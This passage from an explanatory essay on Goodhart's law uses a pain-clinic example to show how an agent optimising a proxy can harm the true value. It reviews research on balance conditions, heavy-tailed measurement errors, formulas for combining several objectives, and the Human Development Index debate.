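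The lower bounds matter less here than in Theorem 2, because a sum of squares increases with each feature only while that feature is not negative. Pushing diversity below 0 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the agent would stop at 0 however low the bound was.

Neth uses a cost that doesn't have this problem. In his example x is happiness, y is beauty, the true value is x + y, and the limit is

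2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

with neither feature below 0. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. An agent that maximises only x ends at about (4.25, 0). From a start at (3, 3), with a value of 6, this is a loss. From (2, 2), with a value of 4, it is a small gain.

Compactness holds in this example for every start, so we can't use it to distinguish starts that lead to a loss from those that lead to a gain. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak in this respect. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the lower bound were low enough, but the actual bound may not be. If y could fall to −1, the agent would end at about (4.29, −1), with a value of 3.29, and even the start at (2, 2) would lead to a loss.

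In another respect the condition is too strong, because it fails for any true utility function that limits how bad things can get. If no state has a utility below 0, for example, then every feasible state has a utility of at least 0. The feasible states go on forever, because features can always fall further without making a state infeasible, so they do not form a compact set. Yet a proxy can do harm even if a patient's life could not get worse without end. Neth shows this by using an S-shaped curve to map x + y to a scale between 0 and 1, which keeps the states in the same order. Compactness now fails, but the best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the agent still ends in the same corner.

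### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that use the lower bounds as they are. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, an agent that maximises the proxy ends with all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance it cannot reach the highest feasible true utility.

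In the running example, the best outcome is (7.07, 7.07). Ability is above 0 there, so Minimal Balance holds for both patients, since it does not depend on where they start. Both end at 10 when they could have had 14.14, but the patient who started at (4, 4) has still gained.

Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A proxy represents only some of these people, and a fair settlement would hardly leave the others with nothing.

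The Actual Balance condition holds if some omitted feature is now above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the present one. When it holds, an agent that maximises the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

The patient who starts at (3, 8) has ability above 0, and the best feasible state with no ability is (10, 0). That state is worth 10, less than the 11 at the start, so Actual Balance holds and the patient ends up worse off. For the patient who starts at (4, 4), the same state is worth more than the 8 at the start, so Actual Balance fails and pursuing relief to the limit leaves this patient better off. In this example, Actual Balance holds for exactly those patients whose starting value is above 10.

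Actual Balance arguably assumes most of what it is supposed to prove, since Theorem 1 already puts the omitted features at their minimum and Actual Balance adds only that this is worse than the present. But the condition is useful because somebody can check it, at least roughly, without a formula for the true value. A doctor can ask whether a patient would exchange her present life for one with the best possible relief and none of the things she now does. The answer only has to rank two states, so Actual Balance, unlike Compactness, is unaffected when Neth compresses the utility scale nonlinearly.

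Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world as it is tends to be at least somewhat balanced. This reason is less convincing for the people who most need help. A patient in so much pain that he can do nothing he cares about might start at (1, 0). His ability is already at its minimum, so pursuing only relief cannot reduce it, and his true value rises from 1 to 10. Patients whom doctors had long left in untreated pain may have been closer to this case than to (3, 8).

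### Loss against the best outcome and against the status quo

The two conditions correspond to two ways of measuring the loss from pursuing a proxy. Neth's ideal proxy loss is the true value of the best feasible outcome minus the true value of the outcome the proxy leads to, and Minimal Balance ensures that this loss is positive. Actual proxy loss replaces the best feasible outcome with the starting state, and Actual Balance ensures that this loss is positive.

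| | Start at (3, 8) | Start at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| True value at the start | 11 | 8 |
| Highest true value on the way | 14.14 | 13.17 |
| True value at (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails |
| Ideal proxy loss | 4.14 | 4.14 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1 | −2 |

These losses matter for different decisions. If the clinic can only pursue the pain score to the limit or leave the patient's care as it is, it should decide by actual proxy loss, leaving the first patient's care as it is and pursuing the score for the second. If the clinic could instead find out the patient's true value and maximise it, this would be better than pursuing the pain score as long as the burden of finding out, measured in the same units as the true value, was below the ideal proxy loss of 4.14. For the first patient, though, leaving care as it is already beats pursuing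 the score, so finding out is worthwhile only if the burden is below 3.14 (14.14 less 11). The clinic would have to estimate these figures before it knew the true value.

Both losses compare end points, so they exaggerate the harm from an agent that stops early. An agent that stopped at (7.07, 7.07) would cause no loss on either measure.

Adding the omitted feature to the proxy can still leave a large loss. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that go up with every feature that matters but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that for any point on the frontier, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads an agent to an outcome no better than that point. In the running example, the function x + y³/1000 goes up with both relief and ability. But the second term is tiny when ability is low and never exceeds 1, so an agent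 that maximises this function still ends at (10, 0).

Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that such proxies exist, not how likely anyone is to end up with one. Counting every feature also has a benefit, because the agent always ends on the frontier and so wastes no ability.

### When the measure contains errors

So far the measure of relief has been exact, but real measures contain errors. Even a measure that is right about most outcomes can lead to a terrible choice. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Its utility function assigns the right value to three of the four possible settings. The fourth makes two trains collide, and the function assigns it a 1 instead of a 0. No other setting scores as high, so the agent chooses that setting.

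A hard search favours outcomes whose errors greatly raise their scores, so the size of the rare, large errors matters more than the average error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this precise in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. As in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, their measure is the true value plus an error, which they assume is independent of the true value. They keep only the top-scoring fraction of the options and work out what happens to the true value as that fraction shrinks. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly larger values become rare.

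Suppose the true value of an option is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and errors follow an exponential distribution, where each additional unit of size makes an error rarer by the same factor. As the clinic becomes more selective, the average true value of the remaining options rises and then levels off. After that, a higher score is no longer evidence of a higher true value, but being more selective does no harm.

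When errors follow a power law, very large errors are much more common. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the remaining options first increases, then falls sharply. This happens because an option with a low true value needs a larger error to reach the threshold than a good option does. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it can be expected to overshoot, so the highest scores among the remaining options tend to belong to the worse ones. As the threshold keeps rising, the average true value returns to what it would be without selection.

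*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) separately proves similar results. When errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher scores ends up no better than not selecting. When errors are independent and have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, such selection makes the expected true value grow without limit.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up with no gain. If errors are independent of the true value, choosing options for their high scores is never worse on average than choosing at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. It can still be worse than keeping the clinic's present treatments, if those are already better than a random pick.

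El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are thick-tailed, a measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value should not be used to select more narrowly than the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are rough guides, and the distribution of the true value can change them enormously. In another calculation, the true value also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the errors. By the rule of thumb, the danger would appear at about the top 1 in 256 options, but it actually appears at around the top 1 in 4 million. A clinic that compares forty treatments would be far from that point.

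The error in a pain score from 0 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can't exceed 10. The error in a measure such as pain relief per dollar has no such limit, because dividing by a cost close to zero can turn a small error into a huge one.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is the least plausible assumption in these results, and the running example violates it. If the true value is x + y and the measure is x, the error is −y. This error never exceeds 10 in size, so it has no heavy tail. Yet maximising the measure lowers the patient's true value from 14.14 to 10, because the agent raises x by giving up y. Leaving a feature out of the measure can therefore do harm even when the error has no heavy tail.

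El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case with dependence. An algorithm recommends content and adjusts it when users ask for more or less of something, while the users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top-scoring option can be far from the best even when the correlation is 0.8.

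*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and sorts the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold on the measure rises.

| Case | What happens as the threshold rises | An example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays correlated with the true value, which approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed true value, independent light-tailed errors |
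| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the true value still approaches its maximum | Both follow bell curves, and the true value varies more than the errors |
| Weak | The expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed true value, independent heavy-tailed errors |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the true value is small |

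The 2024 paper uses "weak" and "strong" differently. It calls a case weak if the correlation between the measure and the true value among the top options is near zero, and strong if that correlation is negative. Bell-curve errors therefore count as weak in the 2024 paper and benign in the 2025 paper.

For bell curves centred on zero, the effect of dependence is easy to calculate. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b, and the covariance between them is c, then the expected true value of an option is its measured value times

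(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Let a be 4 and b be 1. With independent errors (c = 0), an option that measures 10 has an expected true value of 8. If errors tend to be high when the true value is high (c = 1), the expected true value drops to 7.1. If errors tend to be low when the true value is high (c = −1), it rises to 10, because only an option with a very high true value can measure 10 despite such errors.

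Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that this case stays benign even when the errors depend on the true value. However, they assume that the true value varies more than the errors, and the formula can turn negative otherwise. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, an option that scores 10 on the measure has an expected true value of −2.5, so pursuing the measure does harm even though every distribution is a bell curve. This could happen at a clinic whose treatments differ little in how much good they do but a lot in how much they sedate patients, if sedation lowers both pain scores and patients' activity.

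In their example of the strong case, they construct the errors so that large ones go with small true values. With lighter-tailed errors, the true value then falls faster as the threshold rises, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Doubling the threshold divides the expected true value by about 4 in one version and by about 16 in a version with lighter tails. When errors depend on true values in this way, knowing the shape of the tail isn't enough to predict the harm.

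### How soon the harm comes

None of these results shows when harm will occur. Theorem 1, the balance conditions and most of the results on tails describe what happens in the limit, as an agent gets ever closer to the highest possible score. Neth acknowledges this and notes that nobody can say how fast the harm comes without assuming more about the agent's route to that score.

In the running example, the point at which the patient becomes worse off than at the start varies widely with the starting position. From (3, 8), an agent can raise relief by almost 7 units before this happens. From (8, 6), which is already on the frontier and past the best outcome, the patient is worse off from the first step. Actual Balance holds for both starting positions, and the agent ends at (10, 0) in both cases.

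Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much optimisation is too much. Their baseline is the value achieved by an agent that knows nothing about the environment or what the designer wants. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless. Under their assumptions, a highly capable agent with a fixed proxy does worse than this baseline unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. The proxy has to identify so many good outcomes that the agent can probably reach at least one, since any single outcome may turn out to be impossible.

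Their main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This assumption fits the patient poorly, since (6, 8) and (6.1, 7.9) are almost equally good for them. They extend the result to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but knowing the value of one group still doesn't help predict the value of another.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. If the policies that look equally good in advance are not all equally good in fact, then some proxy, under some limited amount of optimisation pressure, does better than the baseline. This holds even if the proxy can carry only a little information. The result supports using proxies with restraint, but it shows only that a suitable amount of pressure exists. A clinic could not use it to work out when to stop.

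It is hard to spot when pursuing a proxy starts to do harm, because the true value need not rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues on systems that use a proxy to choose among possible outputs. As the system pursues the proxy harder, the true value may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then improve, depending on the conditions. A measure that is too high by the same amount for every option never does harm, because it still ranks the options correctly.

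In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations with log-normal error, one kind of skewed error, the true value rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. They warn that the calculations may be unreliable. If the pattern is real, someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the best outcomes.

Neth suggests changing the proxy as the agent goes along, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Neth also considers stopping once things get worse. Both approaches require information that the proxy does not provide. The effects on the true value may be delayed, as when a patient who has stopped walking loses strength over several months. Other causes may also hide these effects or produce similar ones. For example, a patient may become less active because of a cold winter. The pain score does not show when the harm begins, because relief rises at every step on the path from (3,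 8) to (10, 0), both before and after (7.07, 7.07).

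## Choosing a formula that combines several measures

A clinic that measures both relief and ability needs a formula to turn them into one number. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results:

wx + (1 − w)y

Here w is the weight on relief, a number between 0 and 1. How to choose it is a separate problem. With w = 0.8, a unit of relief adds 0.8 to the score and a unit of ability adds 0.2, so the agent will give up as much as 4 units of ability for one more unit of relief. This trade-off rate, w divided by 1 − w, is constant in a weighted sum, so the agent will accept the same trade whether the patient is in agony or barely in pain.

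Under the limit on resources, a small increase in relief at a point (x, y) on the quarter-circle reduces ability by x/y times that increase. This ratio rises as relief increases. The agent keeps increasing relief while the ratio is below the formula's trade-off rate, and stops where the two are equal.

| Weight on relief, w | Trade-off rate | The agent's choice | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
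| 0.5 | 1 | (7.07, 7.07) | 14.14 |
| 0.8 | 4 | (9.70, 2.43) | 12.13 |
| 0.95 | 19 | (9.99, 0.53) | 10.51 |

Even a weight of 0.95 leaves the patient a little ability, because the last bits of relief require giving up so much of it. With this curve, small errors in the weight also do little harm. If the clinic sets w at 0.55 when it should be 0.5, the agent chooses (7.74, 6.33), and the patient loses only 0.07 of true value.

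Small errors in the weight matter much more when the frontier is straight. Suppose the limit were x + y = 10, so that gaining a unit of relief always meant losing a unit of ability. With w = 0.51, each swap of ability for relief raises the score by 0.02. This gain never shrinks, so the agent keeps swapping until it reaches (10, 0). With w = 0.49 it ends at (0, 10), and with w = 0.5 every point on the line scores the same. A change of 0.02 in the weight therefore moves the patient from one extreme to the other. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, likewise says that small errors have small effects if the frontier is rounded but are likely to push the outcome to one end if it is flat.

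### Options that no weight selects

Now suppose the clinic has only three plans, which lead to (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At w = 0.5 the first two score 5 each, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 5. So (4, 4) never has the highest weighted sum, even though neither of the other plans beats it on both measures.

On a graph of relief against ability, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and changing the weight tilts the line. The agent picks the last achievable outcome that the line touches as it slides outwards. The point (4, 4) lies inside the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so whatever the weight, at least one of those two outcomes has a higher weighted sum. For the same reason, the agent never picks an outcome in a dent in the frontier, meaning a stretch that lies inside the straight line between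 two other achievable outcomes. A clinic that tried every weight from 0 to 1 would therefore miss any sensible plans that lie in dents.

Other formulas can reach them. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) uses Chebyshev scalarisation for this reason. In its basic form, this formula scores a plan by the plan's largest weighted shortfall from a target, and a lower score is better. With a target of (10, 10) and equal weights, (4, 4) scores best because it falls short by 6 on each measure, while each of the other plans falls short by 10 on one measure.

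A weighted sum misses plans in the dents, which is a fault only if some relief together with some ability is worth more than a lot of either alone. If the true value is x + y, then (4, 4) is worth 8 and the other two plans are worth 10, so the weighted sum should not select (4, 4). Someone who believes the combination is worth more needs a formula whose trade-off rate changes with how much relief and ability the patient already has.

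### Units and normalisation

If the nurse records relief from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 10, each old unit of relief counts as 10. If the clinic keeps equal weights, the agent then maximises 10x + y and moves from (7.07, 7.07) to about (9.95, 1.00). The change of scale alone lowers the patient's true value from 14.14 to 10.9.

A weight is therefore meaningless without stated units. Dividing the weight on relief by 10 would correct the problem here. If a pain score and a daily step count had equal weights, pain would barely affect the result, since an extra 11 steps would outweigh the whole pain scale.

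The common remedy is normalisation, which puts the measures on the same scale. The usual method subtracts the lowest value from each score and divides the result by the range, so that every measure runs from 0 to 1. This cancels the nurse's change, because both versions of the relief score become the same number.

However, the end points then act as weights. Suppose the clinic runs the relief scale from 0 to 10 but the ability scale from 2 to 6, the lowest and highest values among its recent patients. One unit of ability now covers a quarter of its scale, while one unit of relief covers only a tenth. With nominally equal weights and no cap at the top of the scale, the agent chooses 3.71 for relief and 9.28 for ability.

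Taking the end points from the plans on offer also causes a problem, because adding a plan that no one would pick can change which of the others wins. Suppose plan P leads to (6, 4) and plan Q to (3, 6). If the worst plan on each measure scores 0 and the best scores 1, P and Q tie at 1 each. Adding a third plan at (0, 4) stretches the relief scale, which raises Q's relief score from 0 to 0.5, and Q wins by 1.5 to 1. If the third plan is at (3, 0) instead, it stretches the ability scale and P wins by 1.67 to 1. Fixed end points avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose them.

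Armstrong wants normalisation for another reason. An agent that adds together many possible goals will put its effort into the ones that are easy to increase, much as the winner of an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. Rescaling the goals removes that advantage. He concedes that none of the standard methods is perfect, since each introduces small distortions.

### Square roots, logarithms and products

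The simplest way to make the trade-off rate vary is to give each measure diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. With the square-root score √x + √y, for example, raising relief from 0 to 1 adds 1, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. A small gain in relief is worth a gain in ability three times as large for a patient with relief 1 and ability 9, but only a third as large for a patient with relief 9 and ability 1.

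With logarithms, the value of an extra unit falls faster as a measure rises. The score ln x + ln y ranks outcomes in the same order as the product xy and the geometric mean, which for two measures is the square root of the product. A small gain in relief is worth a gain in ability nine times as large at (1, 9), where relief is 1 and ability is 9, but only one-ninth as large at (9, 1).

These formulas remove the sudden jump on the straight frontier. With a weight of 0.51 on relief, the agent chooses (5.20, 4.80) with square roots and (5.10, 4.90) with logarithms. The formulas also allow the agent to choose (4, 4) from the three plans. It does so with square roots for any w between about 0.37 and 0.63, and with logarithms for any w strictly between 0 and 1.

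The product has another advantage: changing the units does not change how it ranks the options. Multiplying every relief score by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves their order alone. But the zero point now affects the choice. If the clinic adds 5 to every relief score, so that the scale runs from 5 to 15, the agent maximises (x + 5)y and chooses (5.93, 8.05).

The product protects against losing all of any one measure, but it ranks outcomes poorly near zero. With outcomes written as (relief, ability), it ranks (0.1, 0.1) above (10, 0), even though the first patient has almost no relief or ability. The product also stays at 0 when relief rises from 1 to 9 for a patient with no ability. Adding 1 to each measure before multiplying would fix both problems, but the ranking would then depend on the units again.

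### Minimums and thresholds

A stricter rule, known as maximin, scores each outcome by its lowest measure. An agent that maximises this score picks (7.07, 7.07) on the curve, (5, 5) on the straight line and (4, 4) from the three plans. It never reduces the lowest measure to raise a higher one.

However, an agent that maximizes the lower measure will give up almost any amount of the higher one for a tiny gain in the lower. The patient who starts at (3, 8) has a minimum of 3, so the agent would prefer (3.1, 3.1), which cuts the true value from 11 to 6.2. The agent also ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. Changing the units has the opposite effect from the one it has on a weighted sum. If the nurse scores relief out of 100, the relief number is high, so the agent favors the other measure and moves the patient to (1.00, 9.95).

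Smooth versions of the minimum soften this. One of them scores each outcome as

−e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ

where e is about 2.718. Low values bring a heavy penalty that fades quickly as a measure rises. The score is −0.050 at (3, 8) and −0.090 at (3.1, 3.1), so the agent keeps the patient's ability. It still strongly favours whichever measure is lower. At (3, 8), a very small gain in relief is worth 148 times as much ability. Multiplying both measures by a large number before applying the formula brings it closer to the strict minimum, so the units decide how soft it is.

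The clinic could instead rank the measures by priority. If it maximises relief and uses ability only to break ties, it ends up at (10, 0). It can avoid this by setting a threshold, raising relief to 6 and then maximising ability. On the curve this gives (6, 8), with a true value of 14, almost the best available.

That result depends on a well-chosen threshold. Among the three plans, the agent picks (4, 4) if the threshold is 4, but (10, 0) if the threshold is 6, because (4, 4) falls short of it. The agent ignores ability until relief reaches the threshold. If no treatment could raise a patient's relief past 5.9, an agent with a threshold of 6 would take away any amount of ability to raise relief from 5.8 to 5.9. Above the threshold, the agent gives no weight to further relief, even if gaining it would reduce ability only slightly.

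The table compares the formulas on the same cases. Weights apply only to the first three formulas, and they are equal in the last two columns. The last column assumes that the clinic converts the scale but forgets to convert its threshold.

| Formula | Curve, w = 0.8 | Straight line, w = 0.51 | Three plans | Curve, relief scored 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (9.70, 2.43) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (9.95, 1.00) |
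| Square roots | (9.29, 3.69) | (5.20, 4.80) | (4, 4) | (9.07, 4.21) |
| Logarithms or product | (8.94, 4.47) | (5.10, 4.90) | (4, 4) | (7.07, 7.07) |
| Minimum | (7.07, 7.07) | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | (1.00, 9.95) |
| Relief of at least 6, then ability | (6, 8) | (6, 4) | (10, 0) | (0.60, 9.98) |

Doctors who plan brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source in or beside the tumour, already use something like thresholds. They want a high dose in the tumour and a low one in organs such as the bladder, and tend to think in terms of desired targets and strict limits. Chen and colleagues turn these targets and limits into a utility function for each measure. Each function rises with the measure but has a ceiling, so no single measure can dominate the rest. It can also penalise a treatment plan heavily for breaking a strict limit. Unlike a single threshold, this allows some trading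 between the limit and the target.

### Experiments with a soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several of these formulas on simple learning agents. They wanted something between a weighted sum and a maximin, and their best candidate was split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). It transforms each objective separately and adds the results. A positive value x becomes ln(x + 1), and a negative value becomes 1 − e⁻ˣ. A gain of 10 adds 2.4 to the score, while a loss of 10 subtracts about 22,000.

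The agents worked in four small grid worlds, each with a performance objective (finish the job quickly) and an "alignment" objective (avoid side effects). In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles, and if it carries both at once, it may drop and break one. Unbreakable Bottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle. In Sokoban, the agent must move a box out of its way, and the quickest push jams the box in a corner. In Doors, the agent can take a shortcut through doors but should close them behind it.

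Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an equally weighted sum and with an earlier threshold method, which brings side effects to an acceptable level before optimizing performance. They also tried SEBA, which squares the side effects but not performance. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every condition 100 times. The table gives average scores during learning on a measure that combines both objectives.

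| Task | SFELLA | Threshold method | Weighted sum | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 28.71 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.48 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | −14.98 |

SFELLA did much better than the others in Breakable Bottles and much worse than the threshold method in Sokoban. Once learning was over, the threshold method and the best of the new formulas differed very little. Where SFELLA helped, it did so by making fewer mistakes during learning. Smith and colleagues attribute this to its smoothness, since an agent with a threshold learns little about performance until it has dealt with side effects. To check this, they rounded the side-effect values to steps of different sizes before applying SFELLA. Its score in Breakable Bottles fell from 6.61 with very fine steps to 1.39 with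 the coarsest.

A good part of the other differences comes from the units in which the objectives are measured. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with one objective or the other multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. When they multiplied the side-effect objective by 10, SFELLA's score in Sokoban rose from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the threshold method's. When they multiplied it by 100, the plain weighted sum rose to 10.86 in Sokoban and to 6.05 in Breakable Bottles, while SFELLA fell to −3.49 in Breakable Bottles. With well-chosen weights, then, a weighted sum nearly matched SFELLA's 6.54 in Breakable Bottles. This is not very surprising, because the measure they used to score the agents is itself a weighted combination, in which a unit of side effects counts for 10 to 50 units of performance.

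SFELLA's lead in Breakable Bottles also disappeared when Smith and colleagues applied the formula to each reward as it arrived rather than to the agent's estimates of future reward. They suggest that a formula should reduce Goodhart effects if it lets no objective dominate. The experiments don't test this, because the agents already had an objective covering the side effects that lowered the final score.

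### Armstrong on unstated diminishing returns

Armstrong argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is optimal, and that people fear it because they have left something out of the formula. His example is a robot that can move one square left or right on each turn. Its correct goal rewards it either for each turn it spends in the left-hand square or for each turn it spends in the right-hand square. The robot considers the left-hand goal slightly more likely and can't find out more, so it maximises expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

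This is the straight frontier again, with probabilities as the weights. A small difference in probability makes the second goal irrelevant. Although this seems wrong, even someone who held only the second goal would tell the robot to pick one square and stay there if they had to choose its policy before learning which goal it would find more likely. Each goal is equally likely to come out ahead, and dividing the time between the squares would waste turns travelling.

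If each additional turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy changes completely, and the robot keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong thinks that human values also have diminishing returns, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. In his view, people fear Goodhart outcomes partly because they know that real values have diminishing returns but picture an agent whose formula has none.

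For the patient, this would mean that anyone who recoils from (10, 0) on the straight line does not really believe that the true value is x + y, and should write a formula that reflects what they do believe. This advice is useful but limited. Armstrong adds further conditions before one can stop worrying: the agent must weigh all the candidate goals instead of pursuing the most likely one, the goals must be on comparable scales, and the right goal must be among the candidates and not be penalized for being complicated. He thinks the last condition is the hardest to ensure. Giving relief diminishing returns does not protect an ability that the formula leaves out.

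A reader of the essay objects that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that getting it wrong causes a milder form of the same problem. Averaging over several possible shapes doesn't help much, because the one that diminishes most slowly dominates the average for large values. For example, √x is 10 and ln x is 4.6 at x = 100, but they are 1,000 and 13.8 at x = 1,000,000. Armstrong replies that these functions can be normalised too, which again raises the question of which end points to use.

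In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong pushes the point further. Let U be the proxy and V the true value, and suppose V at first rises with U, then more slowly, and finally falls. Now define another possible true value:

V′ = 2U − V

V′ rises at the same rate as U while V does, faster than U when V begins to lag, and more than twice as fast as U when V falls. Someone with values V′ would find that pursuing the proxy hard worked out better than expected. So using a proxy does not by itself imply harm, and people who expect harm must already know something about human values.

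In the running example, U is relief and V is x + y, so V′ is x − y. This describes a patient who wants relief and the least possible ability to do things. *All I know is Goodhart* has a similar case about a nail factory, where the odd value is twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of true nails. Readers of Armstrong's post complain that such a V′ is cheating, because its definition contains the proxy. They have a reason to expect reverse cases to be rare, since people choose a proxy to fit their values, but Armstrong claims only that such cases are possible.

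His more natural example is someone who cares about total well-being and adopts the proxy "do the best for the worst off". One reader points out that this proxy is unusually safe because if the worst-off person's well-being rises without limit, the average has to rise too. The same holds for the patient, whose total of relief and ability is always at least twice the lower of the two. Raising the minimum to 7 therefore guarantees a total of at least 14, while raising relief alone to 7 guarantees only 7. For the patient who starts at (3, 8), the guaranteed total exceeds the starting total of 11 only once the minimum passes 5.5. Before that, the total can fall even as the minimum rises, as in the move to (3.1, 3.1), which lowers the total to 6.2.

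### The Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over such a formula is about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one number for each country. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of the three normalised measures. That year the programme switched to a geometric mean, a change that *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) describes as arguably the most significant innovation in measurement in the programme's report.

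The new HDI was meant to stop treating its three components as perfect substitutes, where a point of one always makes up for a point of another. The defence of the new index in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* gives the example of a country that has just been through a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, and should put more emphasis on health than before. But with an arithmetic mean, a point of health adds the same amount to the index whether health is good or terrible.

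Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) how much extra yearly income per person would exactly make up for losing one year of life expectancy under the index's new formula. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, the amount was $0.51, so a policy that raised yearly income by 52 cents a person and shortened life expectancy by a year would raise the country's score. The amount was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest amount was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

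The figure is so low because of how the geometric mean behaves near zero. Income enters the index as a logarithm, measured from a floor. According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, the end points are now $100 and $75,000 for income and 20 and 85 years for life expectancy. In a geometric mean, raising any component by 1% has the same effect on the index. For a country with income G and life expectancy L, one more year raises the life component by a fraction 1/(L − 20), and one more dollar raises the income component by a fraction 1/(G × ln(G/100)). The implied price of a year of life is therefore

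G × ln(G/100) / (L − 20)

As income approaches the floor, the logarithm and the price both approach zero. With the arithmetic mean and the same end points, the price is always about 10% of income.

Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution was a bad feature of the old index but thought there was a better way to remove it. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) recommends the Chakravarty index, which averages a power of each component, such as its square root. The table shows the implied price of a year under all three formulas for two imaginary countries, calculated with the current end points.

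| Formula | Income $200, life expectancy 60 | Income $50,000, life expectancy 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $20 | $5,090 |
| Average of square roots | $8 | $5,140 |
| Geometric mean | $3.50 | $5,180 |

The three hardly differ for the rich country, where the components are all high. For the poor one, the geometric mean gives a value about a sixth of the arithmetic mean's. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean had lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries.

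Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index, replied that imperfect substitution implies low prices in very poor countries, because a country that does much worse on income than on health should care more about income. He also denied that the prices measure the value of a life, writing in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the HDI "is not a utility function" but an index of capabilities.

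Ravallion found these two replies hard to reconcile. How far one component can substitute for another is a question of trade-offs, so Rodríguez could hardly call the old trade-offs a defect and the new ones irrelevant. Ravallion seems right. Even if the HDI was not meant as a utility function, a government that set out to raise its score would be using it as one, and would act on a price of 51 cents whether or not anyone had intended that price. In a post for the World Bank, Ravallion suggests that the signal to countries like Zimbabwe may be an unintended result of how the components were combined.

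Curving a formula to protect whichever measure is lowest can thus produce strange trade-offs of its own, especially near the bottom of a scale. Before using a formula, the clinic can check for this by calculating how much loss of ability a unit of relief would offset at several points, including very bad ones, and asking whether the patient would agree.

### Whether one number can represent several objectives

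All of these formulas produce a single number, and some researchers doubt that one number is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a number for each step that depends only on the current state and action. They prove that a reward of this kind can replace several separate ones, ranking every possible policy in the same order, only if that order comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

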